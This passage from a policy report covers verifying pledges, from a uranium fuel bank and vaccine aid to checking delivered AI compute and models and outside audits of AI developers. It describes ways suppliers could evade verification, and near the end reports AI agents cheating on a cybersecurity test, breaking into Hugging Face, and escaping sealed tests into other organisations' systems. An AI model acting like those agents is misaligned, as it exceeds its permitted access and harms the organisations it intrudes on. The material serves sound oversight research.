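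NucNet, a nuclear news agency, put the total paid or pledged at about $125 million plus €25 million. The United States had paid $49 million, Kuwait $10 million and Norway $5 million. The United Arab Emirates had pledged $10 million, and the European Union had paid €20 million of its €25 million. These dollar amounts add up to $74 million, so NTI's share was presumably the remaining $50 million or so. Kazakhstan contributed by hosting the bank.

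The reserve consists of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the city of Oskemen. The IAEA manages the stock, while the plant's operator is responsible for its safety and security. A state can buy from it only if it meets four conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power station. NTI specifies that the cause can't be technical or commercial.
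- The state can't get the fuel on the open market, from another government or by any other means.
- It has a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA and is complying with it.
- It has signed a supply agreement and paid the full cost of restocking the bank. The agreement limits the uranium to making fuel for power reactors.

According to the IAEA, its director general decides whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the board informed. This probably makes it harder for a board member to block a sale to a rival, since the board has already approved the criteria. The third condition is necessary to keep the bank from helping a weapons programme, but it also excludes some of the states most likely to lose their suppliers.

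The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports, citing the Ulba plant, that nobody had requested uranium from the bank since it became operational in December 2019. The bank is meant as a last resort and may reassure governments without selling anything, so the lack of requests isn't evidence of failure. But nobody has tested how quickly the IAEA would approve a request, or whether the uranium would reach a country under political pressure.

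The reserve is also small. It could refuel one large reactor two or three times, so it could not help several countries for long if they all lost their suppliers at once. It holds material for making fuel, not finished fuel rods, so a country would still need a company willing to make the rods.

According to the IAEA, donors initially pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036. That is about $9 million for each year of operation. Some of that money bought uranium, which the bank could still sell. A reserve of compute would be harder to maintain, because chips become outdated.

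### Counting results before paying

In results-based aid, a funder pays a government or clinic for each result it achieves, such as a vaccinated child, instead of paying its costs in advance. The World Bank launched Program-for-Results, a lending programme of this kind, in January 2012. Someone other than the payee often counts the results, as GPRBA's *Independent Verification in Results-Based Financing* describes. GPRBA is a World Bank partnership that promotes these methods.

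One of the largest examples is Plan Nacer, which Argentina started in the mid-2000s for mothers and young children without health insurance. The national government based 60% of each province's maximum grant on the number of people enrolled and the remaining 40% on ten health targets, including early prenatal care and vaccination. An outside auditor checked the provinces' enrolment lists and results against the underlying records, and provinces that had misreported faced financial penalties.

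Information on the cost and effectiveness of this checking is scarce, according to *Verification of Performance in Results-Based Financing Programs*, a case study of Plan Nacer. Vergeer, Heard and colleagues, in *Verification in results-based financing for health*, found little documentation of how different checking strategies affect the results. Cashin, Fleisher and Hashemi (2015), in *Verification of Performance in Results-Based Financing*, address a related concern that health ministries may be unable to sustain intensive checks by outsiders.

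Invented numbers can illustrate how the cost of checking depends on scale. Suppose a region claims 10,000 vaccinations at $20 each, or $200,000, and it costs $15 to trace a child and confirm the vaccination. Checking every child would cost $150,000, or 75% of the payment. Checking a random sample of 200 would cost $3,000, or 1.5%. If a tenth of the claims were false, the estimate from the sample would typically fall between 6% and 14%, which is precise enough to adjust the payment. But for a region claiming only 500 vaccinations, the same sample would cost 30% of the payment. Sampling therefore makes it cheap to check thousands of similar results, but helps much less with a handful of large, unusual ones.

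A funder also has to fine false claims as well as subtract them. If it only reduces the payment by the share of false claims in the sample, a region that reports 9,000 real vaccinations and 1,000 invented ones is still paid, on average, for the 9,000 real ones, the same as if it had reported honestly.

Funders have looked for cheaper ways to verify results. In Indonesia, a World Bank partnership trained the government's internal auditors to do it, according to GPRBA's *Independent Verification*. That probably saves money, but it weakens the auditors' independence, and the Gujarat trial showed how much false reporting can depend on who chooses and pays an auditor.

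### When the measured result can be gamed

An earlier Gavi scheme had serious problems with its count of vaccinated children. From 2000, Gavi offered governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. Auditors visited a sample of clinics to check whether their records matched the national totals.

In *The Lancet* in 2008, Stephen Lim and colleagues compared the official reports with household surveys. Governments had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while the surveys implied about 7.4 million. Gavi had paid around $290 million, but the survey figures would have justified only $150 million.

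Some of this gap came from error rather than fraud. Boston Consulting Group notes that vaccination statistics are often too high because clinics count children outside the target age group, or because the census is out of date. But governments had little reason to correct errors that brought in money. The auditors compared one set of records with another, which couldn't reveal a child whom a clinic recorded but never vaccinated. The surveys came closer to the real result because they asked families directly.

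More checking doesn't help if the count is accurate but measures the wrong thing. A clinic paid for vaccinations may give less time to other patients, even if every vaccination it reports is real. Plan Nacer's ten targets made this kind of gaming harder, but each additional target gave the auditor more to check.

### COVAX

COVAX was an international scheme set up in 2020 to give all countries access to COVID-19 vaccines. It bought doses from manufacturers and distributed others that richer countries donated. Deliveries in 2021 fell far short of its plans:

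| By | Doses expected | Doses delivered | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 640 million | 105 million | 16% |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion | About 900 million | 45% |

The June figures come from Verdict, a business news site, and the year-end figures from Inter Press Service. Gavi's *Joint COVAX Statement* (2021), issued on 8 September, reported 240 million doses delivered and legally binding commitments for up to 4.5 billion, not all of which were due by then.

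The shortfall came from undelivered contracted doses as well as donation pledges that governments broke. Of the 640 million doses expected by June, 480 million were under binding agreements, and deliveries were less than a quarter of that amount. A major supplier had signed a contract but was in India, which banned vaccine exports as infections surged there. A deposit from the manufacturer could not have solved this, because the Indian government controlled exports.

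Gavi also blames vaccine hoarding and a lack of money to get doses from airports to patients. Rich countries had ordered large quantities for themselves and were first in line to receive them.

Donations made up about 60% of COVAX's deliveries in 2021, 543 million of 910 million doses, but many came late. About 310 million arrived in December alone. An independent panel had urged rich countries to redistribute at least 1 billion doses by 1 September, but Devex's *COVID-19 vaccine donations didn’t hit panel recommendation of 1B doses* reported that they missed this goal. Donated doses also reached many African countries erratically, sometimes with little warning, which made it hard to organise clinics and staff. According to Gavi, demand was starting to fall by the time supply was no longer scarce. A pledge that counts only total doses gives equal credit to a dose delivered in June and one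 delivered in December, although the earlier dose could have prevented many more infections.

### Who carries the risk

Paying on delivery moves much of the risk to the supplier, which charges for taking it. Suppose a supplier must spend $100 million now, will be paid in two years, borrows at 8% a year, and sees a 10% chance that the certifier will reject its product. It would need a price of about $130 million to break even on average. If the supplier fails, the funder keeps its money but the recipients still go without. The Serum Institute's delay, for example, did not use up the donors' subsidy, but it left poor countries with two suppliers for a decade.

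A funder that offers too low a price may also end up with no supplier. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the programme's $3.50 price was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that companies would refuse to take part. They stress that the 4% figure depends on what else the donors would have done with the savings. They also think at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50.

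Paying on delivery still requires trust, because the supplier has to believe that the funder will pay. The World Bank's contract was important because without it, a company would have had to build a factory relying only on pledges from governments that might lose office before the company sold any doses.

A reserve largely removes doubt about whether the resource exists, but someone has to pay for it from the first day. If the $100 million spent on stock could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, and storage costs $2 million a year, the reserve costs $7 million a year even if nobody uses it.

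A pledge alone is easy to make because it neither rewards delivery nor sets anything aside. It is especially unreliable when the giver and the recipient need the resource at the same time, as they did with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. A reserve filled before the emergency would have avoided that conflict, but the vaccines did not exist yet.

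## Checking the delivery of computing power and AI models

Inspectors in Iraq could watch food arrive, and the IAEA can weigh the uranium in its fuel bank. Compute is harder to check, because a chip-hour leaves behind only the results of the work, and the supplier usually keeps the only record of it. A copy of a model is easy to receive, but it is hard to tell which model it is, since two files of the same size can contain very different models.

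The hypothetical developer owes universities 250,000 chip-hours a quarter, equivalent to about 114 chips running day and night. A claim that it delivered this computing power can contain up to five separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| The chips exist | Inspectors count them, or chips report their location | Counting is possible now; secure location reports are only proposed |
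| The recipient could use them | Usage records and surprise test jobs | Possible now |
| They ran the agreed work | Signed reports from the hardware; repeating a sample of the work | The reports are on sale, with weaknesses; repetition works in experiments |
| The model is the promised one | Fingerprints of the weights; statistical tests of its answers | Works if the certifier has a genuine copy or fingerprint |
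| Nothing was diverted | Comparing declared work with power use and network traffic | Mostly proposed |

Few contracts need all five. The universities mainly care about the second and third claims, while a treaty that limits AI training would depend heavily on the last.

### Counting chips and testing access

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech way to confirm that chips exist. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show that none are removed. Governments could start doing this immediately, but only where the owner lets the inspectors in.

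A proposed alternative checks a chip's location remotely. Servers in several known places send the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the servers time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds must have come from within 400 km. A chip can delay its reply to seem further away, but it can't seem nearer. The key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can reply from another device. Scher and Thiergart think that chips probably need better protection against tampering before this would be reliable.

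A chip in the right building may still be busy with a paying customer's work. The certifier could test availability by submitting small jobs at random times and checking that they run at the promised speed. If 100 jobs all succeed, the certifier can be 95% confident that the chips were unavailable less than 3% of the time. The jobs would have to look like ordinary research, or the supplier could give them priority. The test records would also help settle a dispute over unused hours.

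### Repeating a sample of the work

To find out what the chips actually did, a certifier can have the supplier log its work and then repeat part of it:

1. The supplier records the inputs, outputs, model and settings of each job.
2. It sends the certifier a hash of each record. The hash doesn't reveal the record, but it prevents the supplier from changing the record later.
3. The certifier picks some of the hashes at random.
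4. The supplier provides the matching records, if necessary inside a secured room.
5. A computer that the certifier trusts reruns those jobs and compares the results.

The certifier checks only a sample of the records because repeating all the work would cancel the benefit of having someone else do it, as *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out. If a share p of the records is false and the certifier checks n of them, it finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 checks, it has a 95% chance of catching a supplier that falsifies 1% of its records, and it needs 3,000 checks for the same chance if the supplier falsifies 0.1%, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies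 the risks of advanced AI.

As with the vaccination claims, these numbers hardly depend on how many records there are. But the formula holds only if the log is complete and every check recognises a false record. It also gives every job equal weight, so a single forbidden job among a million would almost certainly be missed.

Comparing the results is hard because AI chips often give slightly different answers to the same question. They round after each calculation, so adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order may depend on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although its settings should have removed all randomness.

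Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for these differences. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally uses random numbers to choose among the likely ones. If the supplier and the checker start from the same random seed, the checker can predict over 98% of the tokens. For each mismatch, the checker calculates how much higher its own copy of the model scored the token it expected than the one the supplier sent. A different model produces larger gaps than rounding errors usually do.

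The researchers tested whether the method could catch a supplier that cut costs by storing a model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. With 300 tokens, the method scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. A subtler shortcut, which compressed only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

If the supplier also records compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens are enough to detect the 4-bit weights. However, these fingerprints only show that the right model processed the text, so a supplier could generate the text some other way and run it through the right model afterwards.

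Detection was weaker when the supplier and the checker used different chips. With different chips, the standard version of Token-DiFR did not reliably detect a small change in the randomness of word selection in the largest model tested, which has 30 billion parameters. Matching equipment solved this, so a certifier may need some of the same chips as the supplier.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a checker can reproduce outputs exactly on Nvidia hardware. The supplier has to avoid one type of operation and record details such as the chip model and exact weights. The checker can then imitate the original chip's rounding in software, which is slow but may be acceptable for a small sample.

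Training is harder to repeat because each step builds on the one before, so small errors accumulate. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) handles this by dividing fine-tuning, the further training of a model, into blocks that a checker can repeat separately. Larger blocks require less hashing but lead to larger errors, though the errors remained small in the paper's tests.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

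A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation was done correctly, which can be checked without seeing the private data. A supplier could use one to show that it ran a particular model while keeping the weights secret. The main problem is that these proofs take a lot of computing power to produce.

Estimates of proving time differ enormously, even when they use the same measurement. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues assume one such proof for each token, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. Cankaya assumes one for the whole answer, which would take about 13 minutes. The lower figure seems more relevant to an audit, because a model can process a finished text in a single pass and the 803-second proof covered 2,048 tokens.

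On that basis, Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could prove about 11,000 answers a day for a fleet of 200,000. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's answers broke the rules. He estimates that a model 100 times larger would take ten times as much computation per proof, though nobody has tested this at that size.

Current proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so a proof may not describe exactly the calculation the chip performed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists this mismatch as an open problem and still describes proving every step as requiring a lot of computation.

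### Why rivals may not trust the hardware

Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what software it is running, could avoid most of this repetition. It usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's owner. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how it works:

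1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. As the machine starts, the chip makes a hash of each piece of software that it loads.
3. The verifier sends a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and the number.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

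Companies including Apple and Google already use this technology in private AI services. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, used it to run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. The universities could use the technology to confirm that the developer ran their software without letting the developer see their research data.

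A chip's reports are much less convincing between rival governments. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. They can't see how the manufacturer designed and built a chip, and anyone with access to the signing keys could produce false reports without owning one. A Chinese inspector would therefore have to trust an American manufacturer not to help its own government, and an American inspector would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

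Taking a chip apart may not reveal whether it has been tampered with. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious function by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

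The operator also has physical access to the machine. A government that wants to cheat could practise on identical machines elsewhere and then try to open the server and attack it, whereas cloud customers may reasonably assume that nobody will do this. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protected computing technologies in 2024. Manufacturers can't fix some hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million leading AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

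An attestation can also be accurate but incomplete. The hash might cover a program but not a setting that turns off its safety filter. A report on one virtual machine, a software-created computer within a physical one, does not cover others on the same hardware. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, that secretly diverts 1% of its capacity. In just under four months, that 1% could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit on training in MIRI's proposed treaty.

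Public chip designs such as OpenTitan could make auditing easier, although inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory followed the design.

### Checking which model the supplier provides

If the recipient gets a copy of the model, the certifier can compare the file's fingerprint, or hash, with the one it recorded when it evaluated the model. Changing a single weight changes the hash, but so does harmlessly converting the file to another format, so the parties need to agree on the exact format. Gloria Z warns that a poorly designed hashing scheme could give two different models the same hash.

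Many recipients can only send prompts and read replies through an interface, so the supplier could answer some prompts with a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared ways of detecting this, including when suppliers substitute models at random or try to cheat on benchmark tests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so the supplier can't easily recognize them and use the genuine model only for those.

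Substituted models are harder to detect because honest suppliers run the promised model with different settings, which also change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the effect of settings from the effect of substitution. The auditor measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the promised model, adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, and counts those that still look unusual. Too many suggest that the supplier used a different model.

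The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests caught a supplier that replaced 10% of the answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, supplier's usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous version, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
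| A DeepSeek model | 100% | 100% |

Across two promised models and several substitutes, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases. Substitutes closely related to the promised model were the hardest to detect, and in one case the audit missed the substitute completely. This weakness matters for safety because a supplier might let outsiders test one version of a model while using a slightly different one itself.

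Each audit cost less than $0.16 in interface charges and took two to eight minutes of computing on the auditor's own chip. Among 26 honest services, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. An honest service with that rate would have an 88% chance of failing at least one of 30 independent audits, so a certifier shouldn't take away a deposit after a single failed audit.

The company reports that its adapted version of Zhu and colleagues' test never detected 10% substitution in its main comparison. An independent comparison would be useful, especially since the company created the dishonest services itself by mixing answers from different models. These tests also require the weights of the promised model, which outsiders don't have for most leading commercial models.

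### Looking for diverted compute

Repeating logged work can't reveal a job that the supplier left out of the log. A verifier can look for such jobs through compute accounting, which compares the declared work with what the data centre could have done. Signs of a hidden job include declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow and chips that use more power than the declared work needs. These estimates are imprecise, and in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 2% error could hide the work of 2,000 chips.

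Baker and colleagues combine this method with others. Their working paper, written mainly by researchers at RAND, a US research institute, draws on published work and 18 expert interviews. It covers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and it divides verification into four tasks:

- Confirm that the declared work really happened.
- Confirm that this work followed the rules.
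- Look for undeclared work in known data centres.
- Look for hidden data centres.

A cheater can choose the easiest of these tasks to defeat, so excellent checks on declared work achieve little if nobody looks for hidden chips. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which would cover all four tasks:

| Layer | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | The verifier may not trust the chip or its maker |
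| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and other measurements, combined with repeated work | Imprecise, and needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff can report violations confidentially | A small, loyal group may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
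| Intelligence agencies | Governments use spies and intercepted communications | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to confirm |

The second and third layers would also track chips from the factory onwards, to make it harder to assemble a hidden data centre.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if three layers of verification each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. In practice, the failures could be related. For example, a government that can tamper with chips may also be good at intimidating whistleblowers.

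The three technical layers aren't ready for a treaty between adversaries. Baker and colleagues say that cheaters will probably be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress, but that the three layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. Developers have publicly credited 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, so a large project might be difficult to keep secret. But fewer people may know about a violation as AI takes over more of the work.

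### MIRI's design for governments that trust no shared chip

Cankaya tries to avoid relying on any chip that both governments would have to trust. His design would work with existing data centres, and he wants it to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. It would work as follows:

1. Simple devices on the data centre's network make hashes of the traffic that enters and leaves each group of chips.
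2. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The data centre's owner repeats the hashing to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the owner must provide the original data inside an isolated room at the data centre.
4. At least three computers examine the data. The owner trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
5. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

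The two governments would still need to inspect some components together, but these would be simple optical parts with no computer logic. For instance, a splitter that copies a light signal can consist of little more than fused glass fibres.

The computer that reruns a job doesn't need to be trusted. A small trusted device gives it the inputs but not the answer that the owner claimed, so the computer can't copy that answer. The device then compares the computer's answer with the owner's.

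The draft adds a detailed way of handling distrust to Baker and colleagues' network-tap layer, but nobody has built the system it describes. Some of its parts are commercially available, such as the network taps that stock exchanges use. Others still need to be developed, including a tamper-resistant device to remove hidden messages from network traffic. Monitoring training would be harder than monitoring a model's answers, because the chips exchange far more data during training. The design also depends on guards and inspections to stop anyone from bypassing the taps.

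Cankaya leaves open what should happen when a check fails. The cause could be cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. If the owner can always blame a fault, the threat of detection will do little to deter cheating, but if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. He suggests that the parties agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations.

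### When checking exposes secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. A state won't limit its weapons unless it can see that its rival is doing the same. But the inspections needed to show this may also reveal where the rival's forces are and how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can show compliance well enough without making the inspected state too vulnerable.

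Coe and Vaynman examine the Cold War, the arms competition between the world wars, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had reason to fear that UN weapons inspections would help the United States attack its leaders. Its efforts to limit what inspectors could see made other governments suspect that it was hiding weapons.

AI developers face a similar trade-off. A competitor learns fairly little from the number of chips in a building, but can learn which ideas work from a detailed log of experiments. A competitor would gain even more from the weights, because whoever copies them has the model itself. The universities in the example can check a promise of 250,000 chip-hours without seeing the developer's own research. A government that wants to confirm a rival isn't training a forbidden model needs much more information, so the trade-off is most severe for the agreements with the highest stakes.

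Privacy-preserving methods are meant to let an inspector check whether the other side complied while revealing little else. Nuclear researchers have built "information barriers" for this purpose. One measures a warhead's radiation inside a closed device and shows the inspector only a pass or fail. Hashes, trusted execution environments, Cankaya's isolated room and zero-knowledge proofs apply the same idea to AI.

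These methods can make leaks very small. A pass-or-fail result contains at most one bit of information, so 10,000 tests would reveal at most 1,250 bytes, while the weights of a large model can take up hundreds of billions of bytes. But even a single bit can be valuable if it answers the right question, such as whether a rival has adopted a particular training method, so both sides need to approve the tests as well as the format of the results. A rigged device could also send secret signals through the timing of its answers or through deliberate failures, so Cankaya proposes a limit on how many faults the parties will tolerate.

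None of these replies fully removes the trade-off. The owner has to trust an information barrier's equipment to protect its secrets, and the inspector has to trust the same equipment to give a correct result, so the hardware still needs to be audited. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce that dependence but require more computation. If a test fails, the parties also learn little from a bare "no" about what went wrong, so they may have to reveal more at the point when they trust each other least.

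Coe and Vaynman's argument is therefore a serious objection to an ambitious treaty that relies on today's tools, but a much weaker objection to a contract for compute between a company and a university.

### Source code escrow

Software companies have long used escrow to protect their customers. A hospital, for example, might worry that the company that supplies its records system will go bankrupt. The company gives an escrow agent a copy of the program's source code, the human-readable version that programmers need to repair or change it. The agent releases the code to the hospital if the company goes out of business or stops supporting the product.

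A deposit can easily turn out to be useless. It may be out of date, or lack a component that the supplier's own programmers take for granted. Customers can pay for progressively stronger tests:

1. The agent confirms that the files open and match an agreed list.
2. It builds a working program using only the deposited material.
3. It compares this program with the one that the customer uses.
4. It runs the program under realistic conditions.

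The agent should repeat the important tests after each major update, since a perfect copy of an old version may not help the customer.

Much of this would carry over to AI models. A useful deposit would need to include the weights, the software that runs them, the settings and any separate safety filters. The escrow agent could load the model, give it test prompts and compare its answers with those of the supplier's public service. With the weights, it could also run tests such as Token-DiFR or *API-TAIL* on commercial models that outsiders normally can't check. The agent, or a certifier working inside its secured facility, could therefore confirm which model a supplier provides without releasing the weights.

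Testing a model takes more equipment than testing most software, because the largest models need many chips just to run. The supplier may also update the model often, so a deposit could be outdated within weeks. If the contract covers every new version, the agent needs continuing access to some of the supplier's most valuable secrets.

### Weights cannot be recalled

A stolen copy of a dangerous AI model could harm many people who had no part in the agreement, whereas a stolen copy of hospital software mainly harms the company that wrote it. An escrow agent that encrypts its deposit can reduce this risk further by dividing the decryption key among five institutions, so that opening the deposit requires any three of them. One dishonest institution could then neither release the weights alone nor prevent a legitimate release.

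But the key offers no protection once a recipient has opened the file, and further training can remove a model's safeguards. Cankaya describes an experimental way to show that a machine has deleted a file. A verifier fills all the machine's memory with random data, then quickly asks for pieces of that data back. If the machine answers correctly and in time, it has no room left for the old file. This could confirm that one monitored computer no longer holds the weights, but a copy might still exist on a disk in another building.

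Releasing model weights by mistake is much worse than releasing a deposit by mistake, because an arbitrator can order the recipient to repay a deposit. A contract should therefore require stronger evidence for releasing weights than for releasing money, and leave time for an appeal before anyone uses the key.

The recipient often doesn't need a copy of the model's weights. A safety researcher can send prompts to a model in a guarded data centre, and a tester who needs deeper access can work on a machine there. The operator can also limit how fast data leaves the building. At 10,000 bytes a second, enough for a few thousand tokens of text, copying a trillion bytes of weights would take more than three years.

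Access of this kind doesn't help a recipient who fears the supplier will cut it off. If the supplier withdrew, a neutral data centre could use the deposited weights to run the model for the recipient without handing them over. The recipient would depend on the data centre's operator, but the operator could switch the model off if something went wrong.

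## Outside audits of AI developers

Usage records and fingerprints can show how much compute a developer supplied or which model it runs, but not whether that model tried to deceive its makers during training or whether the company's own safety tests would have detected such deception. Outsiders can judge these things only if the developer gives them access to its models, records and staff. A developer can promise that access vaguely, deliver only part of it or withdraw it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised extensive access.

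### From the September pledges to the White House accord

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, got broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. They also approved which of that information METR could publish.

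Security failures that summer put pressure on developers to be more open. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests and entered other organisations' systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR investigated the OpenAI incident and then began work on the Anthropic one.

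Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to internal models, data and staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that on 12 September Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". He gave no date and did not specify which employees' access he meant.

Ten days later, OpenAI explained what it wanted from assessors, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. The claim should state the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims to argue that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence for its safety cases is sound, whether its teams followed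 the conditions in them, and whether its training methods reward deception. It also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter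 rules.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic said that evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and speak to staff. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

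### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own assessors on 16 November. It selected all four, and gave each a different job.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff, for a team of six over four months | Two reports, subject to redaction requests |
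| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
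| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents, for six weeks | One report, subject to redaction requests; no results on internal-only models |

Goodfire's work mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find faults, which is useful but not really an audit. The other three jobs are supposed to reach conclusions that outsiders can use. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

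METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment work would be narrower than METR's own proposal from October, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

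Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any assessor's terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers compute costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce's researchers can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The researchers were due to start in early December, so their report can't appear before 2027.

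Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that the company skipped a test, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or a record showing that the test was skipped. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but it also lets the company keep a true and damaging statement out of the report when no document supports it.

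### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

OpenAI can reasonably say it has given outsiders a lot of access. According to its announcement, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes at length, assessors may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, among other things. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside experts, said they get "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, the company says no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

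Some developers also fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. That risk is hard to dismiss because the same few organisations assess several rival companies.

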